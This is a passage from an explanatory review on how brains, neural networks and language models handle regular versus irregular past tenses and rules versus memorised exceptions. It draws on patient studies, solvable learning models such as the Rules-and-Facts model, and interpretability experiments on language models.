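Joanisse and Seidenberg's network learned to handle regular and irregular verbs differently, although they had not built in that distinction. The connections from sounds to sounds learned the common pattern, which would turn "take" into "taked". To produce "took", the network needed a signal from the unit for "take" to counteract that pattern. It relied less on the units for regular verbs, and invented verbs had no units.

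They then cut connections at random. Cutting the semantic units' connections severely impaired irregular verbs and only slightly impaired the others, which resembles the pattern in JLU and the Alzheimer's patients. Damage to the sound units impaired invented verbs most but harmed regular and irregular verbs about equally, according to Miozzo and Gordon. The network reproduced FCL's difficulty with invented verbs but not the gap between 69% and 20% on real verbs.

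Miozzo and Gordon also objected to the word "semantic". A unit that stands for "walk" carries no information about walking, and nothing in the network represents the similarity in meaning between "walk" and "run". The units are labels that distinguish one verb from another. Damaging them imitates AW's condition well, because AW lost words but not their meanings. But labels cannot explain why patients with Alzheimer's disease lose facts and irregular verbs together. Modellers could add real meanings to explain those patients, but they would then have to explain VP.

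It is also debatable whether this network has a single route. In a later review, Joanisse described the theory as one type of processing mechanism distributed across several brain regions. If a route is anything that damage can remove while sparing the rest, the network has something close to two, one through the sounds and one through the verb's own unit. The remaining disagreement is whether each past tense comes from one route, as in dual-route theory, or from both in proportions that vary by verb, as "kept" and "walked" do in Joanisse and Seidenberg's network.

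Semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects are, offers a direct test of whether irregular verbs depend on meaning. If they do, these patients should have trouble with "spoke" but not "talked". Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues found a large difference in that direction in *Deficits in irregular past-tense verb morphology associated with degraded semantic knowledge* (2001). In *Dissociations in processing past tense morphology* (2002), Tyler, De Mornay Davies and colleagues studied four patients who had difficulty with both meaning and irregular verbs after a brain infection. All four had extensive damage to the left inferior temporal gyrus, a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that AW's stroke appears to have spared.

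However, the two losses do not always occur together. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* (2021), a review and modelling paper, describes two patients with semantic dementia followed over time. Their knowledge of meaning declined first, and language problems followed as the damage spread. The paper suggests that meanings and irregular past tenses may lie close together in the brain because both are arbitrary, without either depending on the other. This explanation also fits AW and VP, whereas a strict dependence on meaning does not.

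### Whether regular past tenses are harder to say

FCL had more trouble with regular verbs, which meaning cannot explain. The single-route explanation is that regular past tenses are harder to pronounce. "Blinked" has two consonants before its vowel and three after it, while "thought" has one on each side. The regular ending always adds a sound, but irregular verbs often just change a vowel. McClelland and Patterson report that the regular past tenses in Ullman's study ended in 2.0 consonants on average, compared with 1.2 for the irregular ones.

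Bird, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003), in *Deficits in phonology and past-tense morphology*, tested this explanation. They screened 50 people with non-fluent aphasia and selected ten who did better on irregular verbs than on regular ones. They gave these patients 34 pairs of verbs whose past tenses had the same arrangement of consonants and vowels, such as "tried" and "brought". The paired verbs were also about equally common and equally easy to picture.

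| | Irregular, first lists | Regular, first lists | Irregular, matched | Regular, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 37% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Repeating a word | 68% | 47% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading aloud | 44% | 24% | 41% | 27% |

The advantage for irregular verbs disappeared in the first two tasks. It remained in reading, but Bird and colleagues explained that in other ways. Some irregular past tenses, like "ground" and "left", are also other words, and these patients read concrete words more easily. They also often misread a regular form as a similar-looking noun, such as "flower" for "flowed".

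In another test, the patients did not have to speak, only to hear two words and judge whether they were the same. They often failed to tell "man" from "manned", but had just as much trouble with "men" and "mend", where the final "d" does not mark tense. This is good evidence that their problem with sounds was not limited to pronunciation or to verbs.

Bird and colleagues selected the patients for doing better on irregular verbs, so some of the original difference may have been luck and would have shrunk on any second list, matched or not. But the difference in reading persisted, which suggests that luck was not the main cause. The sentence task was also so hard for these patients that they got fewer than a third of the matched verbs right, which leaves less room for a difference between the two kinds of verb to appear. About half of their errors were too unlike the target for Bird and colleagues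 to classify.

Ullman and colleagues also objected that if patients say "walk" for "walked" because they drop the final sound, they should also say "kep" for "kept", but their patients never did. Bird and colleagues' patients made only a few errors of this kind, such as "hel" for "held". When they repeated words, the bare stem made up 20% of their errors on regular verbs, compared with 2% of their errors on irregular ones. Bird and colleagues point out that losing a sound from "danced" can leave the real word "dance", while the same kind of slip turns "rang" into "ran" or "rank". That explains some of the difference between regular and irregular verbs, but it doesn't fully explain why errors like "kep" were so rare.

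The Parkinson's results are open to the same criticism about sounds. Ullman and colleagues matched the ends of the words in their second test but not the beginnings, so it included pairs like "ate" and "stayed". McClelland and Patterson add that the patients often distorted invented verbs, saying "pragged" for "plagged", but still put a correct ending on 91% of them, which patients who had lost the rule should not be able to do.

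The KE family, some of whom have an inherited speech disorder, once seemed to provide similar evidence. Early reports, based on a few words, described a particular difficulty with regular endings. When Vargha-Khadem and colleagues used a longer and better-controlled list, the affected family members had equal difficulty with regular and irregular verbs.

Studies of priming provide better evidence of a difference not caused by pronunciation. In priming, hearing one word makes a listener quicker to recognise a related one, as "jumped" does for "jump". *Fronto-temporal brain systems supporting spoken language comprehension*, which reviews such experiments, reports that the strength of priming was related to brain-scan signals in left parietal areas for irregular past tenses and in other areas for regular ones. A listener can split "smiled" into "smile" and an ending, but cannot split most irregular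 forms this way. The experiments therefore suggest that regular endings need some extra processing, but they do not show that this processing follows a rule rather than learned associations.

### Other languages and a modern network

If the explanation based on sound is right, the pattern should differ between languages, because they form their past tenses differently. The dual-route theory instead implies that the damage causing non-fluent aphasia should impair regular verbs in any language that has them.

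Penke and Westermann (2006), in *Broca's area and inflectional morphology*, tested 13 German and 12 Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia, a non-fluent type. Most had a selective problem with irregular forms, and none had one with regular forms. Yasmeen Faroqi-Shah's 2007 meta-analysis covered 66 people with non-fluent aphasia across seven languages. Krauska and Feldman (2022) plotted her data in *Modeling the regular/irregular dissociation in non-fluent aphasia in a recurrent neural network*. Many of the German and Dutch speakers did well on regular verbs, but their scores on irregular ones varied widely. The English speakers were scattered around the line of equal performance, and some did better on regular verbs. On this evidence, FCL is an unusual patient. *Mental Time Travel and Time Reference Difficulties in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2022 review, also notes that later studies of language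 disorders did not consistently find the double dissociation.

Krauska and Feldman then asked whether damage to a modern single-route network could produce FCL's pattern. They used the same encoder-decoder design as Kirov and Cotterell and trained it on three sets of verbs. Irregular verbs made up less than 5% of the examples in the first set, 26% in the second and 95% in the third. The second set reflects how often people meet irregular verbs in English. After training, they set a random 5% to 100% of the connection weights to zero and tested the network on 80 regular and 80 irregular verbs it had already seen.

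After damage, the network trained on few irregular verbs did better on regular verbs, while the one trained on 95% irregular verbs did better on irregular verbs. The network trained with English proportions still did better on regular verbs in most runs. Krauska and Feldman then changed the training so that the network practised most on the verbs it predicted least well. This brought the English version close to equal performance on the two kinds of verb, as in many of the English-speaking patients, but did not reproduce FCL's pattern.

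Krauska and Feldman's results show that the mixture of verbs in training can determine which kind survives damage, even when the network has no separate rule mechanism. The results account less well for Ullman's two patients, because the clear advantage for irregular verbs required a training set unlike English, and no single network produced both patterns. Krauska and Feldman left fluent aphasia, the condition JLU had, for later work.

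### Double dissociation without separate stores

Even if better studies found clear cases of both losses, they would not prove that there are two separate mechanisms. Psychologists have often treated this pattern, called a double dissociation, as close to proof, but in 1995 David Plaut used a reading network to show that the inference is flawed.

The network learned to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a set of features. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Feed-forward connections carried information from the spelling to the meaning. Recurrent connections then passed activity around repeatedly, which let the network correct a rough first attempt by filling in features that belonged together.

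Concrete words benefited more from this correction because each had many features that could support one another. Abstract words had fewer features, so they relied more on an accurate first attempt. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more. Every word used both sets of connections, so the network had no separate module for either kind of word. Yet standard reasoning from such results would conclude that it had one for each, as McClelland and Lupyan point out in *Commentary on Thomas*.

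The network did have two parts with different jobs, and the damage showed that the two kinds of word depended on them to different degrees. But it would be a mistake to name each part after the kind of word that suffered when it was damaged. Similarly, a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs would show that they depend differently on some resource. That resource might be a store of exceptions or a rule mechanism, but it might also be knowledge that distinguishes one verb from another, or the ability to handle groups of consonants. The same ambiguity arises when researchers ablate parts of a language model.

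Chance can produce opposite losses too. Plaut found that random damage to either set of connections could sometimes harm either kind of word more. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with one route and one mechanism, and argued that they were only the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose, for example, that brain damage affects regular and irregular verbs equally on average, but that the gap between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one patient in 44 will score at least 40 points higher on irregular verbs, and as many will score at least 40 points higher on regular verbs. A group of 200 patients would include four or five of each, and researchers are most likely to write about those patients.

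This could well explain a single patient like FCL, whose gap was 49 points. It doesn't explain semantic dementia well, because patients with that disease tended to have difficulty with the same kind of verb.

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists several ways to damage a network, including removing connections, removing whole units and adding noise to either. Modellers have often assumed that these methods are equivalent, but Krauska and Feldman warn that each can affect a network differently. A match between a patient and a damaged network is therefore more convincing if it holds for several forms of damage.

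Evidence from damage can still be useful. Chater argues that double dissociation is not a generally reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits. His example is phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read most familiar words but have trouble reading invented ones. This is only a single dissociation, yet it has been hard to reproduce in some single-network models of reading.

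## A solvable model that learns a rule and memorises exceptions

When damage separates two abilities in a patient, researchers still have to guess what the damaged part did, but they don't have to guess in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová introduced such a model, the Rules-and-Facts model, in March 2026. It shows that a single learner can keep a rule and a set of exceptions in separate components, even though both are spread over the same units.

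### The task and its two errors

Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Most training examples are labelled with the rule's output. The rest, a share ε, are the "facts", and their labels are chosen by coin flip. The data doesn't indicate which examples are facts.

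Farné and colleagues score the learner twice:

- generalisation error = the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule's
- memorisation error = the share of facts on which its answer differs from the label in training

Guessing gives 50% error on both. About half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, and the other half contradict it, as "went" contradicts the "-ed" pattern. A learner that had learned the rule perfectly and stored nothing else would therefore have 0% error on the first and 50% on the second.

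### Why a linear learner has to compromise

A linear learner has the same form as the rule. It has one adjustable weight for each of the d numbers, and its answer is the sign of the weighted sum. If its weights match the rule's, it gets half of the facts wrong. To fit more facts, it has to move its weights away from the rule, which makes it less accurate on new inputs.

With d weights and ordinary squared-error training, the learner can fit any set of labels for up to d examples. But at exactly d examples, fitting them all raises its generalisation error to 50%. With more examples, it learns the rule more accurately, but its memorisation error rises towards 50%. Farné and colleagues found no setting at which both errors were reasonably low.

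### One kernel with two terms

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel learner gives each training example a coefficient, and its score for an input is the sum of those coefficients, each multiplied by the similarity between that example and the input. Farné and colleagues show that for their task a whole class of kernels behaves like this simple one:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

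Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The constants μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the linear and quadratic terms.

Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, and μ₁ and μ⋆ are both 1. Two unrelated inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.01, positive or negative, so the linear term contributes about 0.01 in magnitude and the quadratic term only about 0.0001. When a training example appears again, its overlap with the stored copy is 1, and both terms contribute 1.

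Now take a fact with the label +1 to which the linear term, summed over all the training examples, gives a score of −0.4. To fit the label, training has to supply the missing 1.4:

1. Training gives this example a coefficient of 1.4.
2. When the same input comes back, the quadratic term adds 1.4 × 1² = 1.4. The total is −0.4 + 1.4 = +1, which is correct.
3. When an unrelated input arrives, the quadratic term adds 1.4 × 0.01² = 0.00014.

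Even with 22,000 training examples whose coefficients were this size, the quadratic contributions to a new input would typically add up to only about 0.04, because their signs would be mixed, compared with a typical linear score of about 0.6. The linear contributions are larger and do not cancel, because most examples follow the same rule. The linear term therefore applies the rule to new inputs, while the quadratic term matters mainly when the input is a training example.

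Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, weakens the stored correction. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the equations reduce to:

- score on a new input = linear score
- score on a training example = linear score + s × (label − linear score), where s = μ⋆² / (μ⋆² + λ)

With no penalty, s is 1 and the learner recalls every fact. Removing the quadratic term sets s to 0 and leaves only the linear score.

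### Results with 10% facts

Farné and colleagues plot a case in which 10% of the training labels are random and there are two rule-following examples for every input dimension. The lowest generalisation error any method could achieve on this data is 20.1%, which is well above zero because there are too few examples to determine the rule.

The paper compares the linear learner with two kernels that correspond to very wide neural networks. The first layer of each network is random, and training adjusts only the output weights. One network uses the S-shaped erf function in its hidden units, and the other uses ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. With squared-error training and the best penalty for each, all three learners reach a generalisation error of 20.8% but lose different numbers of facts. The other figures in this table follow from the published formulas,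 and the last row shows a kernel with the ideal balance between its two terms.

| Learner | μ⋆²/μ₁² | New inputs wrong, best penalty | Facts wrong, best penalty | New inputs wrong, penalty near zero | Facts wrong, penalty near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Ideal balance | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

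The quadratic term also helps with the rule. It absorbs labels that the linear term fits badly, so those labels distort the linear term less. A penalty has the same effect. The generalisation error depends only on the two effects combined, (λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁², and the best value of this quantity with 10% facts is 0.94. The erf learner's quadratic term contributes only 0.09, so the learner needs a large penalty to make up the difference, and that penalty erases facts, whereas the ideal kernel needs no penalty.

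With the hinge loss as the training objective instead, the best generalisation errors were 20.9% for the linear learner, 20.7% for erf and 20.3% for ReLU. No kernel reached both optima at once with this loss, although some came close.

Once the dataset is large, quadrupling it halves these learners' generalisation error, whereas the best possible method would cut the error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network could improve that quickly and also remember the facts.

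### Removing one term at a time

The same formulas give the effect of deleting either term from the ideally balanced learner, which amounts to a calculated lesion:

| | Facts recalled | New inputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 79% |
| Quadratic term removed | 76% | 79% |
| Linear term removed | 96% | 50% |

Chance is 50% in both columns, so this is a clear double dissociation. It satisfies the strongest of the three claims about separate routes, because removing the rule leaves nearly all of the facts and removing the store does not affect the rule. The first removal still leaves recall well above chance, because the linear term had already shifted slightly towards the facts.

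Yet the learner has no separate modules for memory and rules. In the network version, every hidden unit responds to its input partly linearly and partly non-linearly, so every unit contributes to both terms. Only removing the right combination of the units' activity would reveal the separation, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

The idea of splitting a predictor into two components predates the Rules-and-Facts model. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of statistical theory, describes predictors with a simple component that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" one that fits the noise in the training data and does no harm elsewhere. *Mind the spikes* (2023) builds such spikes into a neural network by adding tiny, rapid oscillations to its activation function, then separates the two components in the trained network. In that work, the memorised labels are errors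 that the predictor can fit without harm, whereas in the Rules-and-Facts model they are part of what the predictor has to learn.

### Exceptions that distort the rule

The clean separation depends on the inputs being random. If two inputs overlapped by 0.5 instead of 0.01, the quadratic term would apply a quarter of the correction stored for one to the other. Real exceptions are often related to one another, as "sing" is to "ring" and "bring", and to the regular cases.

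Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, solved a model with a more structured exception. Their learner must rank, for example, nine teams from comparisons between neighbours, such as team 1 beating team 2 and team 2 beating team 3. The one exception to this order is that team 6 beats team 4. The learner must then predict the results for pairs it has never seen.

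The solution has the same form as the equations above. For an unseen pair, the score is the difference between the two teams' learned ranks. For a pair in the training data, the learner adds a correction that responds only to that pair. But here the exception also changes the ranks. A ranking cannot place 4 above 5, 5 above 6 and 6 above 4, and training penalises both large ranks and large corrections. The solution with the smallest total penalty usually has ranks that rise from team 4 to team 6 when they should fall. This lowers the ranks of teams 1 to 3 and raises those of teams 7 to 9. If the penalty is strong enough, or the pair-specific part of the representation is large enough, the learner predicts that team 7 beats team 3, although neither team is in the exception.

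Cheng and Lippl looked for the same mistake in four language models with one to four billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on invented hierarchies of sports teams and poker hands. The models usually ranked a pair correctly when both items were on the same side of the exception, but did so much less consistently when the pair spanned it. In one experiment, they retrained only the final layer of a model, with increasing penalties. Accuracy on team 3 against team 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on team 1 against team 3 declined but never fell that far. The theory predicted this unusual error, which is good evidence in its favour, although the evidence is only behavioural.

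### Networks that learn their own features

The equations of the Rules-and-Facts model cover fixed features, random inputs and a linear rule. To see how much of the theory carries over to real images, Farné and colleagues built a version from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule is that cats have the label +1 and dogs −1, and each fact is a photograph of a car with a random label. In the first tests, 20% of the training images were facts. Kernel learners showed the same kind of trade-off as in the theory, but their results no longer matched its numerical predictions. Two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ should have performed identically, but they did not.

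They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on 6,144 photographs, of which 1,228 were cars. After training, they froze everything except the output weights and refitted those with penalties of different strengths. In a two-layer network with random, untrained features, the output weights that best distinguished new cats from dogs mislabelled many of the cars. Training the two-layer network improved both scores and reduced the trade-off between them. In a trained four-layer network with about the same number of parameters, the output weights that were best on new cats and dogs still labelled every car correctly.

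A deep network can thus learn features that let one set of output weights use both kinds of information. Farné and colleagues do not explain how training produces such features, and they caution that depth may not be the cause. The design is also a weak test of whether networks treat facts and rules differently. All the facts are about cars and all the rule's examples are animals, so a network could keep them apart by subject matter. The cars do not contradict the rule either, so they are more like standalone facts, such as capital cities, than exceptions, such as irregular verbs.

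Experiments on modular addition avoid this problem, because the facts and the rule concern the same sums. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with 97 hours, 60 + 60 makes 23. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer networks on such sums after replacing some of the answers with random ones. In one experiment, 35% of the training answers were random, and the network learned nearly all of them while also getting nearly all unseen sums right. Some of its neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, which is how these networks carry out the addition, while others had irregular weights. When they removed the irregular neurons first, accuracy fell on the random answers but not on unseen sums. Removing the wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. When they penalised large weights strongly enough during training,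 the network gave the true sum even for examples it had seen with a wrong answer.

This apparent division between two groups of neurons doesn't hold for every network that learns the task. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with ReLU units and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks answered new sums poorly, but keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights made accuracy on new sums nearly perfect. The discarded part of the weights still reproduced many of the wrong answers. Sorting whole neurons into two groups helped much less, because the same neurons carried both the rule and the exceptions.

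The network had learned the rule even though its answers didn't show it, so failure on new cases is weak evidence that a rule is absent. Liu and Lu could recover the rule because mathematicians had already worked out what a network's solution to modular addition looks like. Nobody has a comparable formula for English verbs or capital cities, so researchers looking for separable components in a language model have to find the right combinations without one, as Merullo and colleagues did when they edited a model's weights.

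## Inflecting invented words: what language models do and what is found inside them

A language model can extend a pattern to a new word in at least two ways. It may apply a rule it extracted from its training examples, or it may retain the examples and treat the new word like the ones it most resembles, which linguists call analogy. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tests which description better fits GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters that was trained on a public text collection, the Pile.

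### Choosing between "-ity" and "-ness"

Hofmann and colleagues studied nouns made from adjectives, such as "availability" and "selfishness". Some kinds of adjective almost always take the same noun ending. In the Pile, for example, all 1,502 nouns formed from adjectives in "-ish" end in "-ness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between "-ity" and "-ness".

Only the variable adjectives can show whether a model uses a rule or analogy. For the invented adjective "friquish", a rule for words in "-ish" gives "friquishness", and so does analogy, because every similar word the model could have stored also takes "-ness". The English past tense has the same problem. A model that gives "plipped" for "plip" may be applying a rule, or forming the word by analogy with "slipped", "tripped" and "clipped".

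Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile:

- The rule model is the one that Albright and Hayes used for the past tense. It compares pairs such as "sensitive, sensitivity", turns what they share into rules, and scores each rule by how reliably it holds. For a new word, it applies the most reliable rule that fits.
- The analogy model keeps every pair and extracts nothing. For a new word, it adds up the similarity to all the stored words that take "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and picks the larger total. A few very similar words can outweigh many that are less similar.

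Each model had one version that counted each distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence. For each ending, Hofmann and colleagues then generated 50 adjectives that did not appear in the Pile and gave them to GPT-J with 12 different prompts. They took the noun with the higher probability as GPT-J's choice. The last four columns show how often each simpler model made the same choice.

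| Adjective ending | "-ity" nouns in the Pile | "-ness" nouns in the Pile | Rules, words counted once | Rules, all occurrences | Analogy, words counted once | Analogy, all occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

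The models disagreed, for example, on the invented adjective "pepulative". Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 form a noun in "-ity" and 27 form one in "-ness", and both versions of the rule model predicted "-ity". But "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy model that counted every occurrence predicted "-ness", as did GPT-J.

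Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy, but their results favour analogy only by a small margin. With 50 adjectives per ending, the best analogy model beat the best rule model by about one adjective for "-ive" (not a statistically significant difference) and about two for "-ous". The best analogy model also disagreed with GPT-J on roughly three adjectives in ten. The analogy model that counted each word once did worse than both rule models, so the advantage depended on word frequency as well as analogy.

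### Frequency effects in regular words

GPT-J could still use analogy for variable endings and a rule for regular ones, as dual-route theory would suggest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues turned to real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

confidence = log probability of the noun in the Pile − log probability of the alternative

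They compared nouns that occur up to ten times in the Pile with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. GPT-J's confidence was higher for the more frequent nouns with all ten adjective endings they tested, including very regular ones like "-less", though the difference was smallest for the most regular endings. If GPT-J formed a class of nouns by rule and stored none of them, frequency should make no difference to its confidence in that class.

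This is good evidence that GPT-J stores many regular nouns, which the strictest dual-route theory rules out. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rule, because a model could have both a rule and stored regular forms. The learner in the Rules-and-Facts model has both, and its stored corrections are smallest where its rule already works best. GPT-J's gain in confidence from frequency follows the same pattern.

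Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The analogy model that counted each word once matched the majority choice most often, for 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 for only 44% and 40%. People seem to generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J gives extra weight to words that occur often. The GPT-4 figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had no access to its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun.

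### A search for two past-tense routes

These experiments used only GPT-J's outputs, so they can't show whether the model contains two mechanisms. Arshavir Blackwell looked inside several models for a past-tense rule and described the results in a series of newsletter posts. This is one researcher's exploratory work with few test items, but it addresses unusually directly whether models have two past-tense routes.

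In *Rule or Rote?* (2026), the second post, Blackwell put invented verbs such as "wug", "blick" and "gorp" into past-tense sentences and measured how often five open models used "-ed". Pythia and Gemma are families of open models, and the number in each model's name is its parameter count in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | Invented verbs | Familiar verbs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
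| Pythia-410M | 54% | 100% | 46 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53% | 96% | 43 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 98% | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 100% | 24 |

Blackwell concluded that the models have a real but partial tendency to add "-ed", and that a true rule would treat "wug" just like "walk". This standard is too strict, because the young children in Berko's study did no better and many psychologists still credited them with a rule. The networks that Liu and Lu trained on modular addition had also learned the rule, but answered new sums poorly until the researchers removed other parts of the weights.

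Blackwell then ran several tests on the models' internal activity:

- **Amplifying an "-ed" feature.** In the largest model, Blackwell found the pattern of activity that responded most cleanly to "-ed" and strengthened it. If this pattern drove the rule, strengthening it should have made the model produce forms like "goed". It had no effect, and a random change of the same strength produced more of these errors. Variations on the test, covering three model sizes and two methods, also found no switch for overregularisation.
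- **Removing the same feature.** The model still produced past tenses normally but became slightly worse at processing them when it read them. The feature therefore seems to help the model recognise the ending, not produce it.
- **Probing for irregularity.** A probe trained to distinguish regular from irregular verbs reached only 62% accuracy. Blackwell would have expected 85–95% if the models represented the distinction clearly.
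- **Ablating components.** Blackwell switched off each component in turn. None of these ablations impaired one kind of verb and spared the other.

The probe result is weaker evidence about dual-route theory than it might seem, because the theory requires a speaker to remember "went" but not to label "go" as irregular. Blackwell's summary, that the model doesn't know "go" is an exception and just remembers "went", fits the theory well.

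The ablations are more relevant, but removing one component at a time can easily miss a division, as removing single neurons did in the small networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Spare components may also compensate for the missing one. Blackwell acknowledges that failing to find a rule does not show that there is none.

For the third post, Blackwell used an optimiser to find the single direction in a model's activity (a particular combination of activity across many neurons) that best produced errors like "goed". The direction produced such errors for 100% of the words left out of the search, although Blackwell warns that the full story is more complicated. Changing activity along one direction can therefore make a model overregularise, but the model may not normally use that direction to form "walked". The optimiser might have found a way to raise the probability of "ed" after any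 verb, or to block the retrieval of "went". To tell these possibilities apart, one would have to remove the direction and see which past tenses the model could no longer form.

### "Walked" as one token and "wug" as several

One of Blackwell's readers pointed out a problem with comparing invented and familiar verbs. A language model receives tokens, not letters, and a program called a tokeniser fixes the list of possible tokens before the model's training begins. Common words often have a token of their own. Rarer words have to be made up of smaller pieces:

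- "walked" may be a single token
- "jumped" may be "jump" + "ed"
- "wug" may be "w" + "ug"

To complete "Yesterday she ...", a model can produce "walked" in one step. To produce "wugged", it has to copy "w" and "ug" correctly and then add an ending, which might be "ged" because the "g" doubles. Besides being new to the model, the invented verb has more tokens and a less familiar spelling, and any of these differences could lower the score. Blackwell accepts that tokenisation may explain some of the gap, but doubts that it could explain all of it.

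The tokeniser can also make the task easier. The network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 had to learn the regular ending from patterns of sound, whereas a language model may already have "ed" as a token, though it must still learn when to use it. Blackwell thinks this advantage explains another result from the series, that the models learned past tenses in the reverse order from children.

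Tokens also complicate experiments on a model's internal activity. If "walked" is one token and "jumped" is two, the last token is the whole word in the first case and only the ending in the second, so a researcher who reads the activity there is comparing a word with an ending. A component that seems to specialise in regular verbs may just respond to words with a separate "ed" token. Blackwell suggests testing models that read one letter at a time.

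### Giving a model an invented token

Another way around the problem is to invent a token instead of a spelling. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to study the choice between "a" and "an". That choice depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter, as in "an hour" and "a university".

Kim and Lee used a probe to predict from a token's embedding, the vector that a model first assigns to it, whether the token begins with a vowel sound. They trained the probe only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. The probe used a single direction in the embeddings, and after Kim and Lee removed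 that direction, a new probe could not reliably recover the distinction.

They then tested whether the models use this direction:

1. They drew a random vector that resembled the embeddings of real words.
2. They removed its component along the sound direction and put back a chosen amount.
3. They assigned the vector to a token that the model had never seen in text.
4. They put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked for an English translation, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw".

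Across 500 such vectors, moving the component from its typical value for consonants to its typical value for vowels shifted all three models from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised an article for a token that was not in their training data, and the test token always had the same length, so this is much cleaner evidence of generalisation than scores on "wug". Kim and Lee found similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, using a different model for each language.

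A model writes the article before the noun, so it has to anticipate the noun. Kim and Lee trained a simple linear map to predict the noun from the model's activity just before the article. In the later layers, the right noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When they changed the part of this activity that corresponded to the noun's first sound, the model switched articles in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

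These results suggest that what a model has learned about individual words can feed into a general pattern rather than bypass it. The spelling of "hour" doesn't reveal that it begins with a vowel sound, so a model has to learn this about the word individually. But "hour" then lies on the same side of the sound direction as "apple", so the model can choose the article in the same way for both.

Irregular verbs may work differently. The experiment can't show how a model would handle an exception like "went", which breaks the "-ed" pattern, because the choice between "a" and "an" has no such exceptions once the first sound is known. Kim and Lee also make clear that they have shown rule-like behaviour, not a symbolic rule inside the model.

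Changing the sound direction only weakly and inconsistently affected the models' answers to direct questions about whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound. A model can therefore rely on different information when it answers questions about language than when it writes ordinary text. This is another reason for caution about the GPT-4 results above, which came from direct questions.

### How models represent tense

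To write "went", a model must determine that the sentence needs the past tense and find the right form of "go". Most work on tense inside language models concerns the first task, which regular and irregular verbs share.

In *TenseLoC*, a peer-reviewed workshop paper, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1 8B in eight languages. Probes could read a verb's tense from the early layers onwards. To find out which activity the model uses, they gave it a complete sentence followed by the same sentence cut off before the verb. They added random noise to the input embeddings, which made the correct verb less likely, and then restored the original activity one layer at a time. Restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16 of 32 did the most to recover the correct verb, and restoring MLP activity did less.

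They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched words that mark tense, such as "did" and "will". Strengthening the features for a given tense raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions by up to 11%. But each question listed three forms of the verb, such as "barks", "barked" and "will bark", so the model only had to choose a letter and never had to form a past tense. The experiment therefore could not distinguish using a rule from recalling a stored form.

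*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) also reports that models use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. A shared signal for "past" is compatible with both theories of the past tense, because in dual-route theory the same signal would trigger both the search for "went" and the rule that produces "walked".

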